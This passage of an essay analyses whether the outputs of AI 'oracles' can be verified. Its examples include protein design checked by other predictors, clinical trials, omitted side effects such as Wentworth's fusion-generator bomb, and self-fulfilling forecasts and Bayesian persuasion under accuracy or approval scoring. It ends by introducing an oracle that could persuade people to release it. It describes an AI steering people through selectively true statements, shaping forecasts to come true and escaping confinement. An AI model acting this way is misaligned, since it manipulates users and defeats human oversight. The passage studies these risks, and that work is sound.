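Terwilliger and colleagues also looked at side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the main chain. Among those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 7 per cent clearly conflicted with the measurements, compared with 2 per cent when they compared two crystals. The rate was also 7 per cent among the 733 amino acids that the original publications had mentioned by name, which the researchers used as a guide to which ones matter for the protein's function. Errors were therefore just as common in the important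 parts. AlphaFold's predictions also didn't account for small molecules that attach to the protein or for its chemical surroundings. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

Yudkowsky's user can now get a second opinion on the fold from another machine in minutes or hours, rather than after a year of laboratory work. But the user still can't verify the fold personally, because the prediction comes from a calculation inside the network that is too large to follow. People trust the network because of its published record on blind tests, much as chess players trust an engine.

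Crystallographers have found a way to use AlphaFold that requires much less trust. X-ray measurements lose part of the information needed to work out a structure, but crystallographers can recover it by starting from a shape close to the right one. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting shapes after every previously measured structure had failed. A badly wrong shape would normally fail to fit the measurements, so a good fit is evidence for the prediction, and the crystallographer doesn't need to know how AlphaFold produced it.

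### Proteins that no organism has made

An oracle's cure for cancer might well be a protein that doesn't exist in nature. Such a protein has no relatives in other species, so there are no evolutionary clues. The new chain may also clump together or fail to fold at all.

Success rates for designed proteins have risen a lot. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the older rates for binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, at below 1 per cent or even 0.01 per cent, depending on the target. In 2025, Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported that, depending on the target, 10 to 100 per cent of the binders they tested from their AI design program, BindCraft, worked. Antibodies, a family of immune-system proteins, have been harder to design. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* reports success rates so low that the researchers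 had to screen large numbers of designs.

These rates also depend on which targets people choose. In the Asterisk interview *AI After Drug Development*, one speaker cites the biologist Claus Wilke's argument that BindCraft works very well but still needs extensive testing. The other speaker is more optimistic about well-studied targets than about ones nobody has characterised. An oracle would be most valuable for the uncharacterised targets.

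Designers typically compute thousands of candidates, filter them and test a small number in the laboratory, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. The filter is usually another AI system. *Modeling the structure-conditioned sequence landscape for large-scale protein design with TriFlow* describes a standard sequence of steps that ends with running the finished design through a predictor such as AlphaFold 3 to check whether the predicted shape matches the intended one.

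Some published success rates count only this last step. *AlphaDesign*, a design method built on AlphaFold, gives a rate of 39.1 per cent for binders of 50 amino acids. A design counted as a success if AlphaFold's prediction came within 2 ångströms of the intended shape with a confidence above 70. Stricter cut-offs reduced the rate to 6 per cent. Neither rate measures how many of the proteins would work in a test tube.

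### When one predictor checks another

Agreement between the oracle and the predictor is certainly evidence, but it isn't obvious that it verifies anything if the user can follow neither of them. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) measured how strong this evidence is in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*. They collected 614 designed proteins from 11 studies published between 2012 and 2021. They counted a design as a success if bacteria produced it, it dissolved, it stayed as single molecules and it had roughly the right kind of fold. Of the 614 designs, 269 succeeded. Most of the others either didn't dissolve or clumped together, and 59 dissolved properly but didn't show the intended fold.

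Garcia and colleagues then tested whether the predictors' confidence scores could distinguish working designs from failed ones. To keep the test fair, they first removed 44 designs with published structures. When a working design and a failed one were picked at random, the working one had the better score about 72 per cent of the time with ESMFold, a predictor based on a language model trained on protein sequences. With AlphaFold 3, the figure was about 60 per cent, and random guessing would give 50. Keeping only the half of the designs with the best AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold scores raised the success rate from 39 to 57 per cent.

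A statistical model that combined all the predictors' scores did no better than ESMFold alone. Consulting more predictors would keep improving the odds if each made separate mistakes, but these tend to be wrong about the same designs, probably because they were trained largely on the same public archive of protein structures.

The predictors' poor performance is understandable. They hadn't been trained to predict whether a protein will dissolve, and an older, physics-based filter had already removed the most obvious failures from the designs. Garcia and colleagues also couldn't compare the predicted shapes with the intended ones, a step that other studies have found helpful. But an oracle's user would have a similar problem, because the available checker measures something close to what the user cares about, and the user may not notice the difference.

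A second predictor can still catch a mistake that the first one missed. The antibody researchers had filtered their designs with a predictor they had adapted for the purpose. Experiments then showed that one design, aimed at the virus that causes COVID-19, attached to the right place but at the wrong angle. AlphaFold 3, which came out later, predicted the actual angle, so it would have led them to reject the design. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and they examined it after they knew the answer.

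Checking becomes much weaker if the design program searches for proteins that score well with the checker. A search over thousands of candidates will find some whose high scores are accurate, but also some that score well only because of the checker's mistakes. This is a reason to discount AlphaDesign's 39.1 per cent, since AlphaFold was used in both the design and the checking. It is also why a user should want a checker that the oracle could not optimise against.

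Agreement between predictors is therefore more like a second opinion than verification. It can justify paying for a laboratory test, which is how designers mostly use it, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

### A trial doesn't need an explanation

People take medicines without being able to derive their effects from the shape of a molecule, and doctors rely on trials instead. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients get the treatment, so the two groups are alike on average in every other way. If one group does better by more than luck could plausibly explain, the treatment is the cause. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the treatment works or who suggested it, so it applies equally to a protein from an oracle and one from a university laboratory.

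Doctors have often used drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. A good explanation also does little to guarantee that a drug will succeed. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach approval, though most of them start with a plausible account of why they should work.

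This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky's example, because a claim that people can't verify by thinking about it may still be verifiable by testing. Karnofsky's rule that users should act only on plans they understand looks too strict, since it would have kept aspirin off the market for 72 years. He could relax it to allow plans that people have tested, which fits his cycle of examining, adjusting and repeating. An oracle that suggested cancer drugs without explanation would still be extremely valuable if one in five of the drugs passed its trials.

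A commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* made a related argument by imagining two rooms that answer scientific questions, such as how a protein folds, on slips of paper. One room contains an oracle and the other a team of scientists with a laboratory. The commenter saw no reason to call the oracle's room more dangerous if both give the same answers. People already have to watch for hidden dangers in scientific discoveries, the commenter argued, and the responsibility lies with whoever applies them.

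Another commenter asked what would happen if the oracle produced a protein that technically answered the request but destroyed the world as a side effect. Scientists might decide not to develop a result if they noticed it was dangerous, but an AI might have no such restriction.

The two rooms are equally dangerous if they give the same answers, but the second commenter argues that they may not. Scientists reject some candidates for reasons that nobody wrote into the request, and an oracle might pass those candidates on. This matters if later testing would miss them. A trial would quickly expose a protein that poisons patients within a week, but other harms are harder to catch.

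### Harms that a trial can miss

Trials can miss rare harms because they include too few patients. If a drug seriously harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that a trial with n treated patients sees no cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. A trial with 3,000 treated patients and no cases is therefore compatible with a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. If ten million people take the drug, it could seriously harm 10,000 of them. Regulators collect reports after approval to find such harms, which works if doctors connect the harm with the drug.

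A drug's harms can appear long after a trial ends. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who had been exposed before birth and became ill in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth could not have found the link, however many women took part.

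A trial also measures effects only on its participants. Farmers in South Asia gave cattle the painkiller diclofenac, which worked well. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure, and several species declined by more than 95 per cent before Lindsay Oaks and colleagues identified the cause in 2004. Adding more cattle to a veterinary trial would not have revealed this harm, because the vultures were not part of the trial. A randomised trial can also miss harm to its own participants. If a treatment harms treated and untreated patients equally, the comparison shows no difference.

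Understanding how a treatment works helps with all of these, mainly because people then know where to look. If researchers know that a cancer protein also attaches to something in heart muscle, they can monitor patients' hearts from the first day. If they know that a drug stays in the body after death, they can ask what eats the remains. Without an explanation, they have to rely on standard tests and on what went wrong with earlier drugs.

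Clinical trials keep people safe by starting with a few volunteers and stopping if something goes wrong. This works only if the harm stays with those volunteers and stopping the treatment limits it. If a single use could set off damage that spreads and can't be undone, as with the commenter's protein, the first test could be the disaster. Most proposed medicines are nothing like this, and trials remain a good way to check them. But a user has to know which kind of proposal the oracle has made before testing it, so they can't rely on the trial to find out.

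## What an accurate answer leaves out

A user who can't safely test a plan has to rely on the oracle's explanation to learn what the plan would do. Even if every line of the explanation is true, it can omit the one consequence that would have made the user reject the plan. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because no readable explanation has room for every consequence.

### The plan that overwrites everyone's music

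Yudkowsky gave two examples in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. In the first, one of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection. In the second, an AI proposes freeing up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. He asked whether the AI would know that music is valuable. If not, it might not list the loss among the plan's effects.

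Suppose the AI displays the storage plan as "frees 200 gigabytes per computer, takes 40 minutes, leaves every program working". All three statements are true, and a user could confirm them. But they would also be true of a plan that deletes only temporary files, so the user can't tell from the display which plan the AI is proposing.

Yudkowsky's general requirement was that the language for describing effects should not lump together outcomes that people value very differently. If D(x) is the description of an outcome x, and U(x) is how much the user values it, then a good description satisfies this rule:

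if D(x) = D(y), then U(x) and U(y) are close.

A designer could satisfy the rule by making the descriptions so detailed that no two outcomes share one. But a home computer can easily hold 300,000 files, and if they all changed, reading about one per second would take 83 hours. Yudkowsky also asked whether an AI that reports changes to files should report changes to its own internal files. The plan affects much besides files, so a user could never finish hearing about all its effects.

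Shortening the list creates a different problem, because it can leave out facts that matter. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe an outcome and the display gives 20 of them, each display is consistent with 2^80 outcomes, or about 10^24. Leaving out the other 80 facts does no harm if they hardly matter, but someone has to know whether they do.

Telling the AI to list only the important changes would produce a readable list, but "important" means important to the user, so the instruction works only if the AI already knows what the user cares about. Simple filters can help. Grouping the changes by file type would show thousands of overwritten audio files, and most people who saw that would not go ahead. Grouping them by size would hide the music. But a designer who chooses file type over size is already using some knowledge of what people keep on their computers.

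Google Maps, Karnofsky's usual example, shows some side effects of a route, such as tolls and ferries, because its designers knew that drivers care about them. The designers of an oracle that plans in every field can't specify by hand which side effects it should mention.

### A reactor that works as described

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes an omission with much higher stakes. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, imagines asking a future language model for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as described. He shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. If he had, the model's answer would have been yes, but nothing in his original request called for that information. Eventually other people work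 out how to do it, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

The physics is speculative, and one commenter pointed out that a bomb-maker would need materials and secrecy as well as a design. But the same problem can arise with other technologies. Building the generator confirmed that the answer was true. The danger came from a use that the person asking hadn't mentioned, and nobody can take back a design once it has been published.

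Wentworth compares this kind of AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. Relying on the operator usually works for saws because the danger is obvious. But powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, where the dangers are also hardest to see. Some saws stop when the blade touches skin, and Wentworth wants AI designers to build in similar protection so that safety doesn't depend on every user asking the right questions every time.

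A commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife, so the argument should show how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A reply in the thread compared each use of the system to a roll of a die. If users miss a vital question with probability p on each use, the chance of n uses without a miss is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 5,000 uses without a miss is less than 1 per cent. A designer who solves the problem in advance takes the risk only once.

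The objector answered that accident rates have been falling for centuries and could keep falling towards zero, so the total risk could stay limited. For example, if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent this year and falls by a tenth every year, the yearly chances never add up to more than 10 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but people reduced accident rates largely by studying accidents. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon, people might not get many chances to learn from disasters.

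Another commenter saw the scenario as misuse, and suggested keeping such models private and restricting what they can do for the public. Other people would do the harm, but the person who asked for the design meant well and presumably wouldn't have published it if the answer had mentioned bombs.

A third commenter explained how a model that imitates human writing might omit the warning. Suppose 99 per cent of the people who invent such a reactor notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1 per cent miss it and publish. A model asked to continue an article on how to build the reactor will then write as that 1 per cent would. The argument is weaker for current language models, because companies also train them to be helpful and to avoid harm.

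### What follow-up questions catch

Karnofsky's design partly remedied this by letting users ask the program questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" If a user fills in the blank with "my music", the answer exposes the storage plan. The user specifies what they care about in the question, so the program doesn't need that information beforehand.

If the program's predictions are right, asking how a plan would affect particular things will reveal any harm to something the user thinks to name. This includes things no designer would have anticipated, such as the only copy of a family photograph. But it depends on the user thinking of the right questions. A careful person might ask how the fusion generator would affect radiation levels, household bills and the risk of fire, get a true and reassuring answer each time, and never think to ask whether the design could be used to make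 a bomb.

These lists are hard to finish. In the LessWrong discussion *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, one participant includes radiation levels in the goal for an AI that designs a fusion reactor. Another asks about toxic chemicals, waste heat and magnets that disrupt electronics, then about escaped self-replicating machines and a second AI that fills the universe with reactors. Most of these problems are easy to understand once someone mentions them, but there is no way to tell when the list is complete.

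People can pool their lists of questions, as engineers and regulators do with checklists. This helps a great deal with dangers that have already hurt someone. It wouldn't have saved the vultures that diclofenac killed, because nobody testing a cattle medicine had a reason to ask about vultures.

The reply in the same discussion was to give the AI smaller tasks, such as building the reactor's auxiliary power system, and have people check each one. Smaller tasks have fewer consequences to review. But the danger in Wentworth's scenario comes from what strangers could do with the finished design, so reviewers could approve every part without noticing the danger.

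Harm can also depend on a combination of circumstances. A comment under Wentworth's essay describes a hypothetical cockpit where one control setting extends the flaps. If another switch is in the wrong position between 4 and 5 pm on a Thursday, the same setting also retracts the landing gear. A pilot who asked whether the setting affects the landing gear would nearly always be told, correctly, that it doesn't. The pilot can't ask about every combination of switches, because even 30 two-position switches have about a billion.

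The user could instead ask, "What else would I object to?" This covers everything, but the system can answer only if it knows what the user would object to. One commenter on the fusion scenario proposed relying on that kind of knowledge by having the system help only once it believed the user understood what the request would lead to. In the fusion case, it would keep talking until the user had understood and approved the consequences for society, which would probably have brought up the bomb. But the proposal also gives the system the goal of producing a particular state of mind in the user, so it might choose which truths to tell based on their effect on the user.

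### What language models know about human values

In 2012, no AI system could sensibly answer a question about what people would object to. Today anyone can ask a language model whether people would mind losing their music to free up storage, and the answer will be yes.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people at MIRI should take language models' ability to judge outcomes as evidence that alignment is easier than they had thought. MIRI had written about the "value identification problem", the problem of specifying, in a form a machine can use, which outcomes people value. Its researchers expected this to be hard because human values are complex. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was on the way to solving the problem about as well as a person could, because people could describe an outcome to it, ask whether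 the outcome was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. He considered this more than understanding human values, because a system that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent.

Barnett's main point, as he restated it a year later, was that many people around 2015 worried that an AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal to the letter, but language models usually do what the user meant. He did not say that MIRI had expected AI to remain ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

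Part of the dispute was about Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which an imaginary device grants wishes exactly as specified. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, but forgets to specify that she be alive and unhurt. In 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the parable was about how much information a system's preferences must contain, which he put at perhaps tens of thousands of yes-or-no answers. He had always expected an AI far more capable than people to know all of this, and said the larger argument was about whether it's easy to make such an AI care. Barnett quotes a similar answer from Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who recalled people saying that "the hard bit is in making it care".

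Yudkowsky's 2012 comment gives Barnett some support. In it, Yudkowsky asks whether the AI knows that music is valuable and mentions "a large understanding-the-human's-utility-function problem", which sounds like a worry about what the AI knows. But the comment also fits his later account, because he was discussing a display routine with no goals. The routine could apply only the knowledge of human values that its designers had managed to build into it, however much the rest of the system knew.

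An oracle can have information about what matters to people without using it to select its answers. The model in Wentworth's scenario has the information that the generator can become a bomb, and surely also that people would object. It leaves the danger out because it selects its answer to fit the request, which was for a generator. More knowledge of human values wouldn't have changed the answer unless that knowledge affected which facts the model included.

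An oracle also has to foresee a consequence before it can report it. It may know that people value music without realizing that a storage plan will overwrite their recordings, or know that people fear bombs without realizing that a particular reactor could become one. Language models have learned from human writing what people value. But that writing won't describe the side effects of a plan nobody has thought of before, so the oracle would have to work them out.

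Barnett's side has a good reply to the concern that an accurate answer can leave out something important. Commenters pointed out that models trained to follow instructions mostly do what people intend, with odd exceptions such as writing a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme. A developer could therefore instruct an oracle to always mention anything the user would object to.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that AI systems now understand concepts such as harmlessness at an early stage of development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky similarly argued that training can now aim at this understanding, because AI acquired it before becoming capable enough to be lethal. The commenter also warned that a system's good behaviour may not show whether it cares about people or is deceiving them.

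### Whether models mention what nobody asked about

Researchers have begun to measure how much language models leave out. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scored 30 models at successive stages of cancer treatment. For each stage, the study separated decisions the models left out from those they got wrong.

| Stage of care | Decisions left out | Decisions wrong |
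|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects of treatment | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

A doctor who checked every decision in the work-up answers would have found almost nothing wrong, even though a third of the necessary decisions were missing. Overall, 29 of the 30 models made more omissions than errors. The study shows only that accuracy is a poor guide to completeness, because the omissions were parts of the task the researchers had set, not dangers outside it.

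*IatroBench* (2026) tested six models on medical scenarios and scored the harm from what the models left out separately from the harm from what they said. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across the models. Average harm from what they said was below 0.5 for four models and about 0.6 for the other two. In the preregistered analysis, omission harm was significantly above the chosen threshold for five models and fell just short of significance for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Another AI model did the scoring and could penalise only the omissions it detected.

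The most direct test of whether models volunteer warnings comes from Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*. They wrote 288 text logs of people's everyday activities and made 128 sets of images, each showing someone in or approaching danger, such as a person about to eat wild mushrooms or leave home with a heater on. The models got no question from the user, but had a standing instruction to act as a reminder assistant. Yuan and colleagues ran each of 36 models 16 times per scenario, and another model judged whether the warnings identified the right risk. The judge was correct in 94.5 per cent of the cases that people checked.

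Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, identified the risk in 71 per cent of its responses to images and 64 per cent of its responses to text. It identified only 55 per cent of the image risks and 45 per cent of the text risks in all 16 runs. Most models could identify most of the risks in at least one run, so they usually had the necessary knowledge. The paper attributes their failure to use it reliably to unstable reasoning in one place and to poor recall of safety facts in another.

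This is fairly strong evidence that those models could know about a danger and still fail to mention it, even when told to look for dangers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test was also easier than an oracle's task in some ways, because every scenario contained a risk, and these were known risks taken from safety books and government websites.

None of the scenarios was safe, so they couldn't show how often the models would raise false alarms. In *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, 14 per cent of responses across all models scored below 65 per cent, and some of these overlooked or misdescribed risks. But models also told calm users to be "hyper-vigilant" and answered a neutral question about harassment with alarming language.

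Adding warnings is a harder way to solve the omission problem when many of them are false alarms. Suppose a plan has 1,000 possible side effects, of which one is serious. A filter that catches 95 per cent of serious effects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones would produce about 50 false warnings. It would probably flag the serious effect too, but the user would have to find it among the false warnings.

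## How true statements can steer the person who hears them

An oracle can leave out an important fact because nobody's request called for it. The danger changes once designers score the oracle on how people respond to its answers. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky describes how designers might come to do this. After the oracle gives a dozen answers that its users would have to take on faith, somebody proposes adding a requirement to the objective that the plan be understandable.

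Whether a plan is understandable depends on its reader, so the designers have to decide which reaction counts as success. Yudkowsky considers three possibilities.

| What the objective scores | What the designers want | What could score well instead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the person's beliefs | A clear and correct explanation | A forecast that comes true because the person believed it |
| Goodness of the outcome | A plan that helps | A false statement that gets people to do what scores well |
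| The person's satisfaction | A useful answer | Persuading the person to take drugs |

Suppose the chance of a flood tonight is 10 per cent, and the objective counts how many people are alive tomorrow. More people will leave town if the oracle announces 90 per cent, so the false answer scores better. This is a problem because Karnofsky wanted people to read plans in case the designers had got the objective wrong, and readers with false information can't tell whether the objective measures what people really want.

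Satisfaction is an even worse measure, since there are many ways to please someone without solving their problem. Asking readers whether they understood the plan doesn't help much, because experimenters have found that people often accept wrong explanations.

An oracle scored on the accuracy of people's beliefs can raise its score by changing either the beliefs or reality so that the two match. This scoring method looks safest because it penalises both lies and flattery, but it also rewards the oracle for making people's beliefs come true.

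### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

Yudkowsky takes an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A sick person asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is near and unavoidable. The person believes this and ends their life in despair. Their death makes the forecast correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Another participant objected that the oracle contradicts itself, because it says the disease will stay and then counts the disease's disappearance as a success. That is a fair criticism of the answer as a plan. But the forecast was a self-fulfilling prediction, meaning that it came true because someone announced it, and an objective that rewards correct forecasts would still reward it.

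*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a hypothetical coma patient, Chris. Tests predict a poor outcome, so doctors withdraw life support and Chris dies. The prediction comes true whether or not Chris would have recovered with treatment, so the doctors get no sign that they may have made a mistake.

An oracle that maximises accuracy might choose a forecast because publishing it makes it true, whereas nobody chose Chris's prognosis for its effect. Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail. A forecast of 20 per cent would be accurate, because most people would leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure would be 20 per cent. A forecast of 95 per cent would also be accurate, because people would rush to withdraw their money and the chance would rise to 95 per cent.

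One common way to score a forecast is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. If the forecaster announces p and the true chance is q, the expected score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

If q is 20 per cent whatever the forecaster announces, then announcing 20 per cent scores −0.50 on average and announcing 95 per cent scores −2.41. For any fixed q, the honest announcement, q itself, scores higher on average than any other. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

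At the bank, however, q depends on p.

| Forecast | Chance of failure after people hear it | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.20 |

An oracle that maximises its expected log score would therefore announce 95 per cent, and the bank would almost certainly fail. The objective includes nothing about banks, and that forecast scores better only because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

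The quadratic score, another strictly proper rule, has the same problem. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split its expected penalty into two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. A forecaster who can't influence the event can reduce only the first part. At the bank, both forecasts have zero error, but the unpredictability falls from 0.16 to about 0.05 if there is a run.

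So far the oracle has chosen between two accurate forecasts, but an inaccurate one may score even better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose chance of failure after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The only accurate forecasts of a run are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Of these, 10 and 90 per cent tie for the best expected log score, at −0.33. But if the oracle announces 97 per cent, the true chance becomes about 94 per cent and the expected score rises to −0.25. No low forecast scores better than about −0.30. The highest-scoring forecast therefore makes a run very likely and also overstates its chance.

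Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes fails to give an accurate forecast the best score, even when only one accurate forecast exists. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, excluding forecasts that rule out an outcome completely. Errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common in their simulations of forecasts with two or more outcomes, but these were toy models and are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

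### When a harmful model looks accurate

A hospital can run into this problem with a simple statistical model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to treat only the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so these patients keep the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help most.

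Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 in 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 in 100 with fast tumours survived six months when everyone got treatment. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast tumours falls to 20 in 100. The gap between the groups has doubled, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A hospital that monitored only this kind of accuracy would think the change had worked.

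The example doesn't depend on fast tumours responding better. In a simplified setting with two groups of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps both groups, and a hospital stops giving it to the group with the worse forecast, the forecasting model will separate survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before. They also prove that if a model's probabilities match the observed outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. A successful warning should often prevent the outcome it predicts, but an oracle scored on accuracy would lose points when that happened.

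*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts that patients who have had stem-cell transplants have less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, so doctors stop offering them ECMO. Fewer of them then survive, and if ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody finds out.

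### Whether an oracle would count its own effects

None of these medical models chooses its forecasts for their effect on doctors. In the 2012 discussion, one participant thought an oracle wouldn't choose its answers for their effect either unless its designers built it to, because the natural design would predict the world without accounting for how each possible answer would change it. Another replied that a general predictor would have plenty of data about its own past answers and could treat them as ordinary facts about the world.

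Either kind of system seems possible, depending on whether anything in its training or search favours answers because of what happens after people hear them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that language models are in effect trained on the log score. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text that already exists, so its prediction can't change what comes next.

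The risk returns if developers train the system on whether its published forecasts came true. Self-fulfilling forecasts would then score well, and training would make similar forecasts more likely. This could happen even if the system never reasoned explicitly about its readers. Karnofsky's fixed printing routine would not prevent it, because the effect comes from the forecast's content rather than its wording.

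### A prosecutor who hides nothing

An oracle can also steer people's beliefs about facts that nobody can change. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

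The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to run. The law requires the prosecutor to report the result fully and truthfully. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases.

The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

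| Defendants | Incriminating report | Clearing report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with incriminating reports are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions. The reports contain no lies, and the judge draws the right conclusion from each one.

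But the judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would be right in 70 of the 100 cases. With the investigation, the judge correctly acquits 40 defendants and correctly convicts 30, also 70 in total. The prosecutor has used the judge's willingness to learn from evidence to get 60 convictions.

The prosecutor's influence is limited because evidence can raise or lower the judge's estimate of guilt in a particular case, but the average estimate over all cases must stay at 30 per cent. If the judge convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least t, the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3/t of cases. That is 60 per cent of cases when the threshold is 50 per cent, and about 33 per cent when it is 90 per cent. A judge who credibly refused to convict without certainty would force the prosecutor to investigate fully, and would then decide every case correctly. But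 nobody can offer certainty about most plans, so a user who followed this rule would reject nearly all of them.

An oracle that scores well when users approve its plans could work like the prosecutor, choosing which simulations to run or which side effects to work out in detail based on how likely the results are to win approval. Requiring it to report all its findings would not prevent this, because the prosecutor also reports everything and the influence comes from deciding what to find out.

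Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor knows the judge's initial estimate of the probability of guilt. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best possible strategy, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20 per cent of all defendants were guilty. Other explanations of the same conviction rate would imply a different percentage of guilty defendants. An oracle with a record of users' past approvals would likewise have some evidence about what persuades them, but would have to interpret that evidence.

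### What sceptical readers can recover

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed a much more reassuring result about selective truth. If a seller can't lie but can withhold evidence, a sufficiently sceptical buyer may still learn everything the seller knows. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's lifetime costs.

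Suppose furnaces have quality ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and sellers can prove their rating for free. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If they first assume that an unlabelled furnace is average, they will pay for a 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 gain by showing their rating, so only furnaces rated 1 to 3 remain unlabelled. These average 2, so sellers with a 3 now gain by showing theirs. The remaining furnaces average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs as well. Buyers can then conclude that any seller who stays silent has a 1.

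A user could apply the same scepticism to an oracle. If an explanation of a storage plan doesn't mention what happens to the music, the user could assume the worst and reject the plan. To score well for approval, an oracle would then have to mention the music whenever its plan leaves it intact.

In practice, though, people are often not sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

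The furnace buyer also knows that a rating exists and that the seller has it, but someone who has never thought of a fusion generator as a possible bomb won't notice that the explanation doesn't mention bombs. A user who assumed the worst about every unmentioned consequence would have to reject every plan, because no readable explanation covers every consequence.

The result also doesn't protect the judge from Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who has no unreported evidence for the judge to suspect. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers information in secret and has limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but this scepticism can't reveal what the sender chose not to find out.

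### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose making an oracle's score independent of its influence on readers. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely capable and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it from confinement.

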